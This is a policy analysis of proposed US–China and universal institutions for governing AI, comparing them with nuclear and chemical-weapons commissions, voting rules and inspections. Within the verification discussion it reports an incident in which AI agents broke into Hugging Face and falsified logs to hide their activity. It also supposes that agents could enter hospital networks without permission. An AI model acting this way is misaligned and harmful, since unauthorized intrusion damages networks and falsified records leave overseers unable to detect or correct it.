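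Taiwan is a special case because its largest chipmaker, TSMC, produces around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware. China claims Taiwan as its own territory and would almost certainly oppose its joining the agreement as a state. Scher and colleagues propose an arrangement like the one Taiwan has under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

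That arrangement covers inspections but not trade. Under the November draft, only parties may make AI chips, and countries outside the agreement normally could not buy the equipment to make them. Taiwan would therefore need an exception or need to be treated as if it were a party. Either way, China could block sales of new machines to TSMC, because sales between parties need the council's consensus and sales to outsiders need permission from the technical body, which China can overrule. The United States could use the same rules to keep the machines out of China.

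## United States–China talks on AI and the conditions for a joint commission

The draft by Scher and colleagues would give American and Chinese inspectors a say over AI training in every member country. By November 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they had no treaty on AI for a commission to carry out.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

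American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relaying Chinese state radio, reported that they discussed technological risks and global governance, and that China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the talks between officials lapsed.

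AI came up again when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices, partly to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the following week that there would be a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). Diplomats and science officials had led the 2024 talks, but trade negotiators now coordinated the discussions on AI. An analysis from Fudan University described this as practical because the trade teams met often. It predicted that the dialogue would focus more on export controls and the governance of AI models.

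The first round under the new arrangement took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it. Days later, Xi made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two presidents agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

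The two governments also used different names for the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and said both leaders had agreed to the wording. The Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Both sides later confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Three days beforehand, the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the round as due. Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi said there that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

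Bessent said the next day that the presidents had reached an agreement on military AI, but he described it in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying both that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved. Under the second version, an AI system could still choose individual targets in a battle that a general had ordered. No written statement from the talks included either version, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

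Trump then told reporters that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when they would be negotiated, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and he has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

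### Nothing yet for a commission to carry out

The Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) is a useful comparison because it also began with two rivals who had little experience of working together.

| | SCC in 1973 | AI dialogue in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements to carry out | ABM Treaty, Interim Agreement and the 1971 accord on accidental war | None |
| Leaders | A commissioner from each side, appointed for the purpose | The two heads of the trade talks |
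| Meetings | At least two a year, more if either side asked | Dates agreed one round at a time |
| Founding texts | A treaty article, a memorandum and regulations | Parallel announcements by each government |

The most important missing condition is a treaty on AI. Soviet delegates had to answer questions about the Krasnoyarsk radar because their government had promised by treaty not to build one there. China has made no such promise about data centres, so it has no duty to explain one if American officials ask. The two-key rule also has little effect at this stage, since each government can develop AI without the other's agreement.

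A commission could also oversee a treaty that does not limit AI. The SCC oversaw the 1971 accord, which limited no weapons. The accord required each government to tell the other immediately about an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, and to give advance notice of certain missile launches in the other's direction. A similar accord on AI could define an incident by its effects in the other country, and a small commission could review how well the warnings had worked and adjust the definition.

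Washington and Beijing would need offices staffed around the clock to exchange the warnings. Washington and Moscow opened two such offices, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, in 1988. The centers passed on treaty notifications while the commissions argued about the rules. The AI incident channel, if Washington and Beijing build it, would serve the same purpose as the centers, but the two governments do not yet have a commission to work out the rules.

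### What each side wants from the talks

Bessent described modest aims in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings and exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command".

Several American specialists told VOA what the incident channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger for a warning would be if an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks online by itself) got into computers in either country without permission. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus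 on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI.

Chinese proposals overlap with these but would require more. In October, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators and set out three subjects for the November round. It said the governments should agree on grades of risk and on what counts as a serious loss of control. They should also settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, with consequences for failing to report, and let more countries take part in the discussion. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a system.

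The two sides seem closest on notification. A notification deadline would be easier to set than a penalty, because the accused government could veto any penalty. A deadline would still have some value without a penalty. In the 1970s the Soviet Union admitted dismantling old launchers late because it had agreed to an exact date.

They differ more over where the talks should lead. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations would allow. When asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental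 dialogue*, 2026). Neither government has proposed a joint commission in which each would hold a veto.

Some Chinese commentators also doubted American motives, arguing before the September summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race. They predicted that it would tighten its controls on China anyway, according to Asia Times (2026). That prediction came true on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the US Commerce Department issued new rules on China's access to advanced chips.

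### How earlier security channels fared

The United States and China have a longer record of talks on military accidents, but those talks have worked poorly in crises. In January 1998 their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which set up regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air but did not limit what either military could do. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. The consultations had neither prevented the collision nor given the two governments a quick way to settle the dispute that followed.

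In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled a planned talk between theatre commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the MMCA meetings. The militaries resumed contact only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. Officials also held a round of talks on nuclear arms control that month, but in July 2024 China suspended work on a second round because the United States was selling arms to Taiwan.

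In both cases China stopped talks about one danger to protest something else. The nuclear commissions were better protected against this, because a government that walked out put inspections, data and a treaty at risk. New START's commission kept meeting for years after Russia seized Crimea. China gave up much less when it stopped talks in 2022 and 2024. It also objected to American patrols near its coast, so it had less interest than Washington in making them safer.

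The channels were working again in 2026. The MMCA working group met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November, alongside the annual meeting and in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) also mentions that a group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. These meetings show that the two militaries will talk when their presidents want good relations, but the channels have yet to face another crisis over Taiwan.

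An AI incident channel might last longer than the maritime one because the two countries share the danger more evenly. If a runaway program entered a hospital network, China would have no American patrol to protest against and could benefit greatly from a warning from Washington. But the AI dialogue is vulnerable because it is part of the trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the chip rules of 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and the wider trade truce had a deadline in January. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts warned the new curbs and an unfinished tariff deal could test the improvement in relations.

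The Shenzhen summit went ahead despite the chip rules, which is encouraging. But Bessent and He would have to run the incident channel while also handling the next tariff dispute. Commissioners with no responsibility for trade would at least let the two governments argue over chips without having to cancel a meeting on AI accidents.

### A lead instead of parity

Washington and Moscow had roughly comparable arsenals when they negotiated their treaties. Each could destroy the other whatever the exact numbers, so neither gave up a decisive advantage by accepting limits. The limits could differ, as in the Interim Agreement, which froze the two sides' forces at different sizes because each had strengths the other lacked.

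The American government believes the United States is ahead in AI. In May Bessent said this lead made the talks possible, and that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were "this far ahead of us". In November he said China was probably "many years behind" in chips. Scher and colleagues put the gap between American and Chinese AI companies at about six months as of 2025. The estimates can both be right, because a company with worse chips can use more of them, buy or rent others, or write more efficient software.

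An American lead in AI can make talks easier, as Chan also thinks. Trump's confidence gives him room to discuss safety without looking weak. But the lead makes limits harder to agree on. Stopping at the same level of capability would require the United States to wait for China to catch up, while stopping on the same day would keep China behind, so a formula that satisfied one government would look like a defeat to the other.

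Deadlock would also suit both governments if each expected to win the AI race, since neither would expect to lose much by vetoing a limit. McGuire observed that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. One of them must be wrong, but by the time it finds out, the other may no longer need an agreement.

The chip dispute adds a problem that the nuclear negotiators did not have. China wants American chips and the United States decides which ones it may buy, whereas the Soviet Union did not buy its missile guidance systems from American companies. The most advanced chip that China could license in November was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. China would have good reason to ask for better chips in return for accepting limits on their use, but the United States sees the restrictions as a way to keep its lead. China complained about the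 restrictions in Geneva in 2024 and was still complaining after the rules of November 2026.

An agreement on warnings is still possible. A duty to report an escaped AI agent burdens the leader and the follower about equally, and either could be the victim. Parity matters much more for a commission that would enforce a limit on AI development.

### What satellites can and cannot see

The first nuclear agreements limited things that a satellite could photograph, such as silos and radars. A very large data centre is visible too. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that. A site with 100,000 of them therefore needs around 140 megawatts, more than the average demand of 100,000 American homes, as well as large power lines and cooling equipment. A thousand chips need about 1.4 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary industrial building. Scher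 and colleagues therefore think that intelligence services could easily find the larger site but might miss the smaller one.

A missile silo has one purpose, but the same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model at night. Satellite images of a data centre cannot show which task its chips are doing or who is using them. The American rules of 16 November covered chips in overseas data centres because Chinese firms could rent computing power there over the internet. If China had promised not to train a model above a certain size, a company might have broken the promise in a third country while China's own territory looked compliant.

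Destroying equipment would not settle a violation either. American satellites could confirm that the Soviet Union had dismantled a launcher. But a trained model is a set of files, and anyone who has them can copy them to another computer within minutes or hours. An inspector who watches a company delete one copy cannot confirm that no others remain.

Warnings would be easier to agree on than limits, but a government would still have to decide whether to believe them. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. The obvious evidence would be the company's own records, but the agents may have falsified them. When nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they falsified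 logs to try to hide what they were doing, according to VOA. A foreign government would want proof that did not depend on records the agents could access.

Verification of AI limits would therefore need people and monitoring equipment inside data centres, as Scher and colleagues propose. Washington and Moscow took 15 years to get from satellite monitoring to regular on-site inspections. The United States and China could start with the testing methods that Bessent wants to discuss. They could run the same safety tests on a model that anyone can download, compare the results and see whether they understood the tests the same way. This would expose no secrets, but it would be a much smaller step than letting a rival examine an unreleased model.

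### Governments that do not own the systems

The American president could order the air force to remove the shelters from its missile silos, and Soviet leaders could order their armed forces to switch off a radar. But private companies build most of the leading AI systems, so a commissioner who accepted a complaint would have to find a domestic law that allowed the government to act on it.

The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the delay. It took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents had likely carried it out until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the target had been a Chinese network, the American government could not have explained the intrusion to Beijing for about a week, even with a good incident channel, because it would have had to wait for OpenAI's findings.

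The later steps therefore depend on Triolo's first, a domestic duty to report. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that the federal government might move slowly and that California could go first. A California law could require many of the leading American companies to keep records and report incidents, but it could not create an international commission, because the US Constitution bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent. Trump's opposition to regulation makes it uncertain when a national duty to report would follow.

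Private ownership would also give each government an excuse. Moscow could not claim that somebody else had built the Krasnoyarsk radar, but a government today could say that a company had acted without its knowledge, and the other side would find this hard to disprove. Bessent has already alleged that "dangerous" Chinese AI models played a part in cyberattacks. A treaty could deal with this excuse by making each government responsible for everything developed on its territory. That would be a strict rule for a government whose companies publish their models for anyone to download, since it could not recall them.

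Washington already restricts which chips companies may sell and to whom, and in November Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. Beijing also has extensive powers over its technology companies. But neither government has a domestic system designed to keep its promises to the other. The nuclear treaties relied on existing military chains of command, so their negotiators never had to build such a system.

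### Six months between sessions

Nuclear weapons changed slowly enough for negotiators to keep up, though sometimes only barely. The United States and Russia took almost four years, from 1993 to 1997, to agree on the speed at which a missile defence test became illegal. The limit still made sense when they finished because missiles had not become faster.

AI is improving much faster. METR, an American organization that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by the time a skilled person would need. Its main measure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If that length doubles every four months, it would grow to about 2.8 times its starting value in the six months between two sessions of a body like the SCC. Delegates might write a rule for systems that can do 16 hours of a person's work, or two working days. By the next session, they would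 face systems that could do about 45 hours, more than a full working week.

The four-month figure is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated 89 days for the period since 2024, but about seven months for the whole series since 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), put it at 4.2 months, using a stricter version of METR's measure that requires success 80 per cent of the time. The choice makes a large difference over six months:

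| Time for task length to double | Doublings in six months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.1 | 4.1 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 7 months | 0.9 | 1.8 times |

METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its results for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours, so the latest part of the trend is the least certain. The tasks are mostly in software and research. A model that can work for twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and no proposed treaty would yet limit task length. But even at the slowest of the three rates, AI systems would change more between two routine sessions than a missile force did in several years.

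More frequent meetings would help. Under START's deadlines for urgent complaints, the whole process would have ended within 47 days if the complaining side asked for a session as soon as the reply was due. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow by about 30 per cent in that time, so the delegates would still be discussing roughly the same technology at the end.

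Rapid progress in AI weakens a ceiling on computing power, but not a duty to report an AI agent that has entered the other country's computers. At the yearly rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing power needed for a given capability would fall by about 42 per cent between two sessions six months apart, and either government could then veto a lower ceiling.

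## A universal AI organization, and a joint veto inside one

An organization that decides by vote could lower such a ceiling even if Washington or Beijing objected. Two universal organizations already handle dangerous technologies this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the ban on chemical weapons. Both have their own inspectors and can act against a member without its consent, though this has been much easier with some governments than with others.

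### A finding by majority vote

Under the IAEA's statute, each member of its Board of Governors has one vote and none has a veto. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, but most other decisions need only a simple majority of those present and voting. If the board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it must report the breach to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

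The board made such a finding against Iran on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared, and Iran had not credibly explained them. The IAEA's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), held that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution, MyJoyOnline reported.

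With 22 votes cast for or against, 12 in favor would have been enough to make the finding. In a US–Soviet commission, the accused government could have blocked it by itself.

The board was slow to reach that vote, however. Before finding a breach, it passed five resolutions between 2020 and 2024 asking Iran to cooperate. After finding one, it still put off the formal report to the Security Council.

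Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined, so nobody can tell whether the finding alone would have persuaded Iran to cooperate. Iran suspended its work with the agency and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. In November the board demanded full compliance, and Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections there, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. A second war began in February 2026. The Oman Observer's *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026) reported that the board voted again that June. The board finally sent the case to the Security Council in September.

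| Date | Decision of the board | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Iran is not complying with its obligations | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran must comply fully and account for its enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Iran must declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors check it | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | The agency's head must report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

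Russia and China voted against all four resolutions but could not block them. They do have vetoes on the Security Council, so the Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), considered action there unlikely. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in the Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

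Meanwhile, the agency lost track of the uranium it most wanted to count. Before the strikes of June 2025, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. It is unclear how much survived, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

An earlier referral had much more effect. When the board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, Russia and China supported the move. The Council then ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when Iran did not.

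A veto can also help enforcement, as the later history of those sanctions shows. The council lifted them under the 2015 nuclear deal, but any participant in the deal could file a complaint that Iran was not keeping its promises. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September over Russian and Chinese objections. An AI agreement could protect an emergency limit in the same way.

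The Iranian case is still a weak guide to how a vote would work against the United States or China, the two leading powers, which an AI agency would most need to inspect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires full inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. The five recognized nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspection, so the board has never had to judge whether one of them was building too many bombs.

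### An inspection that takes 31 votes to stop

The chemical weapons ban applies to both great powers and small states, and it has a stronger rule on inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, any party can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory. The requesting party sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and Executive Council at the same time. The director-general checks that the request is in order, starts preparing, and must notify the suspected state at least 12 hours before the inspection team arrives.

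The council also has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both governments in the dispute have seats, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if any nine of them don't vote to stop it. In the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, one refusal from Washington or Beijing would be enough to prevent an inspection.

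The inspected state also has some protection. It may shield sensitive installations and data unrelated to chemical weapons, and it can propose other ways to show that it is complying. The convention also lets it keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. Chemicals often leave traces that last longer, but a government could delete a trained AI model within the first hour, so an AI agency would need much faster access.

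As of July 2025, no party had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). In the early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but never asked for one. After a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Britain blamed Russia and had the OPCW test samples, but it did not ask for inspectors to go to Russia.

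Governments probably avoid requesting inspections because a request might reveal what their spies know, and because a search that found nothing would seem to clear the suspect. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some violations, but nobody knows whether a great power would let inspectors in.

The OPCW has found other ways to investigate. States have asked it for special missions in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. In 2024 Ukraine requested a visit after a reported attack in the Dnipropetrovsk region. The OPCW (2025) reports that its team collected samples Ukraine had taken, and that two laboratories identified the riot control agent CS in them.

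A country can invite inspectors onto its own territory in this way without its attacker's consent. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, an AI organization could likewise send investigators to the hospital. They could examine the hospital's computers, which the agent's developer does not control, and Chinese officials would give their report more weight than an American one.

The OPCW's members can also widen its powers by vote. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24, with Russia opposed, to let it name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

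Routine inspections have been the OPCW's largest success. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that eight states had declared, including more than 70,000 tonnes of the most dangerous category. The United States and Russia were two of the eight, so both have let an international staff watch them destroy weapons. But neither country still valued those weapons much, whereas American and Chinese leaders value advanced AI highly.

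A universal organization also depends on its members to make practical arrangements for inspections. In May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not told it where an inspection team could enter their country, and others had not arranged long-term visas for inspectors. A member that wanted to delay an inspection could use such gaps as an excuse, as Russia did under New START.

### What more members add, and what they cost

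Supporters of a two-key body argue that a universal organization would still need both Washington and Beijing, and that the two would be less willing to join if other countries could outvote them. The United States proposed something similar in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

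Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible later only because the two superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They doubt that a broad AI agreement can succeed until the major powers have a similar understanding of what they would gain from restraint. A joint veto has this problem as much as a universal organization does, because no voting rule can create an interest in restraint that the two governments lack.

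The strongest argument for wider membership is how concentrated the chip industry is. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making advanced chips depend on between one and three companies, while the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

Several of the companies Belfield has in mind are outside the United States and China. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese firms supply essential equipment and materials. None of these countries' governments would have a key in a two-key body, but the agreement would fail if their companies sold freely to countries outside it. These governments might cooperate under American pressure, but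 they would have more reason to if they had helped write the rules.

The IAEA's statute reserves seats on its board, without a veto, for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology and for the most advanced member in each region that has none of the ten. A similar rule for AI could give seats to the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would not help Taiwan, because China would try to keep Taiwan out of any organization tied to the UN.

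Two delegations can also keep secrets more easily than an organization with hundreds of staff. The IAEA's statute forbids its employees to take instructions from governments or disclose industrial secrets, and the OPCW has kept some secrets for decades. Its annual report still calls one of the eight countries that gave up chemical weapons only "a State Party", because that government asked not to be named. But when the IAEA held a closed meeting on Iran, diplomats gave reporters the vote count the same day.

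AI would be a harder case than either, because inspectors might have to examine training code that is worth stealing. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing more complex technology required close technical work and a high degree of trust. An AI company might get used to a few inspectors from one rival country, but would find it harder to trust inspectors from 50 countries. The organization could reduce the risk of theft by having its staff run agreed tests on the company's own machines and take away only the results.

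A universal organization would be more legitimate than a US–China body. If Washington and Beijing quietly waived a rule on AI agents, much as Washington and Moscow did for the RS-24 missile, a country such as Kenya could be harmed without having had a say. Hatz also notes the criticism that clubs of advanced states deepen global inequality. But one vote for each state would give countries with no AI industry as much say as those with the most to lose from a bad rule. This is probably why Scher and colleagues' earlier draft, which proposed a 15-state council, guaranteed seats to five great powers.

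An AI organization could be large and still act quickly, as long as its urgent measures took effect unless members stopped them. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its council only 12 hours to stop an inspection. The limit can be that short because the inspection goes ahead if the council does nothing. By contrast, amending the IAEA's statute takes a two-thirds vote at its General Conference and acceptance by two-thirds of all members, so an amendment stays on hold until dozens of parliaments act. The conference approved an amendment to enlarge the board in 1999, and more than 25 years later too few members had accepted it.

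### Positions in 2026

China wants any global body to be part of the UN system. In October 2023 its foreign ministry said it supported UN discussions on creating an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered to host it in Shanghai. A year later, President Xi Jinping called for "a consensus-based global governance framework" and for measures to prevent a loss of control over AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of these statements. MIRI advocates a treaty and chose the encouraging ones, but none commits China to accepting an inspection.

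An organization of 190 states that acted only by consensus would give every state a veto, so deadlock would be more likely than in a body where only two states have one. China's record at the IAEA suggests it is wary of majority decisions. With Russia and Iran, it complained that reporting Iran to the Security Council risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". A universal AI agency that suited Beijing might therefore have no power to find China in breach.

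The UN already has two AI bodies, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 expert members who assess research on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together for talks, and the assembly scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel could help governments agree on facts, which the US–Russian commissions often failed to do, but neither body can set limits or send inspectors.

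The American government has opposed going further. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

OpenAI has suggested a global AI governance body that the United States would lead and China could join. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described the idea on 13 May 2026, hours before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Fox Business's *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* reported that he compared it to the IAEA and thought it could grow out of links between the US government's AI testing centre and similar institutes abroad. It was unclear whether the Trump administration would want China to take part.

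The comparison with the IAEA is awkward because no country formally leads that agency, and the United States has one vote on its board, like every other board member. China would be unlikely to join a body that was American-led in any stronger sense. A network of testing institutes would be easier to start, since its members could compare methods without giving anyone power over their companies. That would suit OpenAI, which would be subject to inspection if an agency with inspectors were created instead.

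Belfield's plan would begin among American allies, without China. Their AI safety institutes already work together, and he proposes turning that cooperation into an International AI Agency. The agency would check whether each country properly regulates its most advanced AI developers, and countries without an approved regulatory system could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could also train the largest models in a joint project, and would seek agreements with adversaries only as the project's last step.

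The plan gives countries a real incentive to join, which OpenAI's idea does not. But the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so the penalty for staying out is already partly in force, and China is working hard to make its own chips. Beijing would also see the plan much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build. He acknowledges that the case for them would be much weaker if developers found ways to train advanced models with far less computing power.

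### Two co-chairs in Geneva

The United States and the Soviet Union once shared control of a larger body. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament opened in Geneva in March 1962 with five Western members, five from the Soviet bloc and eight that belonged to neither alliance. France refused to take its seat, and China was not invited. The American and Soviet delegates were permanent co-chairmen and met privately to arrange the committee's business and draft its reports. The committee worked by consensus and could not bind anyone, so other governments could reject whatever the co-chairmen produced.

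The co-chairs' greatest achievement was the NPT. In 1965 each side published its own draft. The two governments disagreed mainly over NATO's plans for sharing nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany access to the bomb. The other members could not settle this dispute, and the two governments worked out a compromise in private talks in late 1966.

On 24 August 1967 the co-chairs presented separate but identical drafts to the committee. They left the article on inspections blank because several West European states wanted to keep their own inspectors instead of relying entirely on the IAEA. The co-chairs filled in the article in January 1968 and submitted a joint text in March.

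The other members had little power over the central bargain but did change other terms. The 1967 draft mentioned nuclear disarmament only in its preamble. After pressure from Mexico, Sweden and others, the final treaty obliged its parties to negotiate on disarmament "in good faith". It also strengthened the promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and set an initial term of 25 years instead of an indefinite one. The UN General Assembly obtained a few more changes before endorsing the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

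The smaller states had this influence because a non-proliferation treaty would have been pointless without their signatures. Smaller states would have similar influence over an AI agreement if they made chips or could host large data centres, but a country that could do neither would have much less to bargain with.

The committee also produced the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, after the co-chairs again presented identical drafts. The treaty banned a whole class of weapons but had no inspectors and no organization to enforce it. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. When two powers write a treaty for all countries, they may choose the terms that constrain them least.

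France stayed away throughout. China, which took its seat at the UN in 1971, refused to join and accused the superpowers of dominating the committee. Many non-aligned members also resented the co-chairs' control and complained that the two had made no progress on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Adding members in 1969 and 1975 did not satisfy them. At a special session of the General Assembly on disarmament in 1978, governments agreed to replace the committee with one of 40 members and a chairmanship that rotated every month. France took part from 1979 and China from 1980.

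The new body kept the consensus rule. In 1992 it completed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which included the challenge inspections and was stronger than the treaty the co-chairs had managed for biological weapons. But in 1996 India blocked the text of a nuclear test ban, and other governments had to take it to the General Assembly. The body has not completed a treaty since. Removing the co-chairs brought in two nuclear powers that had stayed away, but it also left any one of dozens of governments able to stop the work.

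### Where a joint veto could go

The NPT suggests how a mixed design might divide the work. Two governments wrote most of the rules, but a universal organization checks whether other states follow them. The finding against Iran in 2025 rested on a treaty that Moscow had helped to draft, and Moscow could not veto it. A mixed AI organization could likewise keep the joint veto for writing rules and remove it from inspections and findings:

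| Decision | November 2025 draft | Possible mixed design |
|---|---|---|
| New or looser rules | The United States and China agree | The two agree on a text, then a majority of a wider council approves it |
| Emergency limit | Lapses after 30 days unless both agree to keep it | Stays until both agree to lift it |
| Challenge inspection | Both must approve | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council stop it |
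| Finding of a breach | Both must agree | A majority of the council decides, without the accused |

Washington and Beijing would have a strong reason to join such an organization, because nobody could write new restrictions without them. The organization would also protect other countries from the two relaxing a rule for their own convenience. The inspection rule is the weak point, because each government would most want a veto when inspectors were about to enter one of its own secret sites, and neither has shown any sign of giving up that veto.

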